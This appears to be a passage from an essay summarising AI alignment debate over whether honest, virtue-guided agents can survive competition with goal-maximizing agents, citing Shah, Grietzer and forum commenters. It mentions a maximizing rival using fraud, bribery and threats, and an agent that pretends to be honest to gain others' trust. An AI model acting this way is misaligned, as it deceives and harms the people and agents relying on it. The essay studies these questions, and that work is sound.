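Agents without fixed goals might lose out to agents that maximize. One critic of *Aligning to Virtues* wrote that an AI committed to honesty and fair play would be at a disadvantage against one that does whatever it takes to win. A commenter on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* argued that goal-directed agents are economically efficient from the start, while the alternatives have to be made both safe and efficient, so competition might push developers back towards building goal-directed agents.

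Shah thought this was a significant point, and he had already written in his post that superintelligent AI will probably be goal-directed by default for economic reasons. He answered that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. If developers understood the danger, the alternatives could perform worse and still be worth building.

Grietzer thinks that practices are especially stable under competition and further training. When a kind act succeeds and makes later kindness easier, its success also strengthens the habit of kindness. But a maximizer has to monitor every tool it creates, as the government had to monitor its secret police.

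But Grietzer's argument applies only under ordinary circumstances, and for mathematics it compares only mathematical actions. Honest research may advance science better than any other kind of research, but a rival can also use fraud, bribery and threats. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who only wanted to maximize truth would use such methods. Honest scientists can compete with these rivals only if journals and colleagues usually catch the cheating.

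How stable these agents are therefore depends on the other agents around them. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* pointed out that even the richest people rely on others and face consequences for ignoring social norms, but expected this pressure to weaken once advanced AI lets people manage without each other. The post argues that honest agents can trust one another and so work together better. This helps them only if they can recognize each other, because otherwise an agent that pretends to be honest gets the same benefits. Another commenter therefore thought that researchers would need to be able to verify a model's honesty by examining its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
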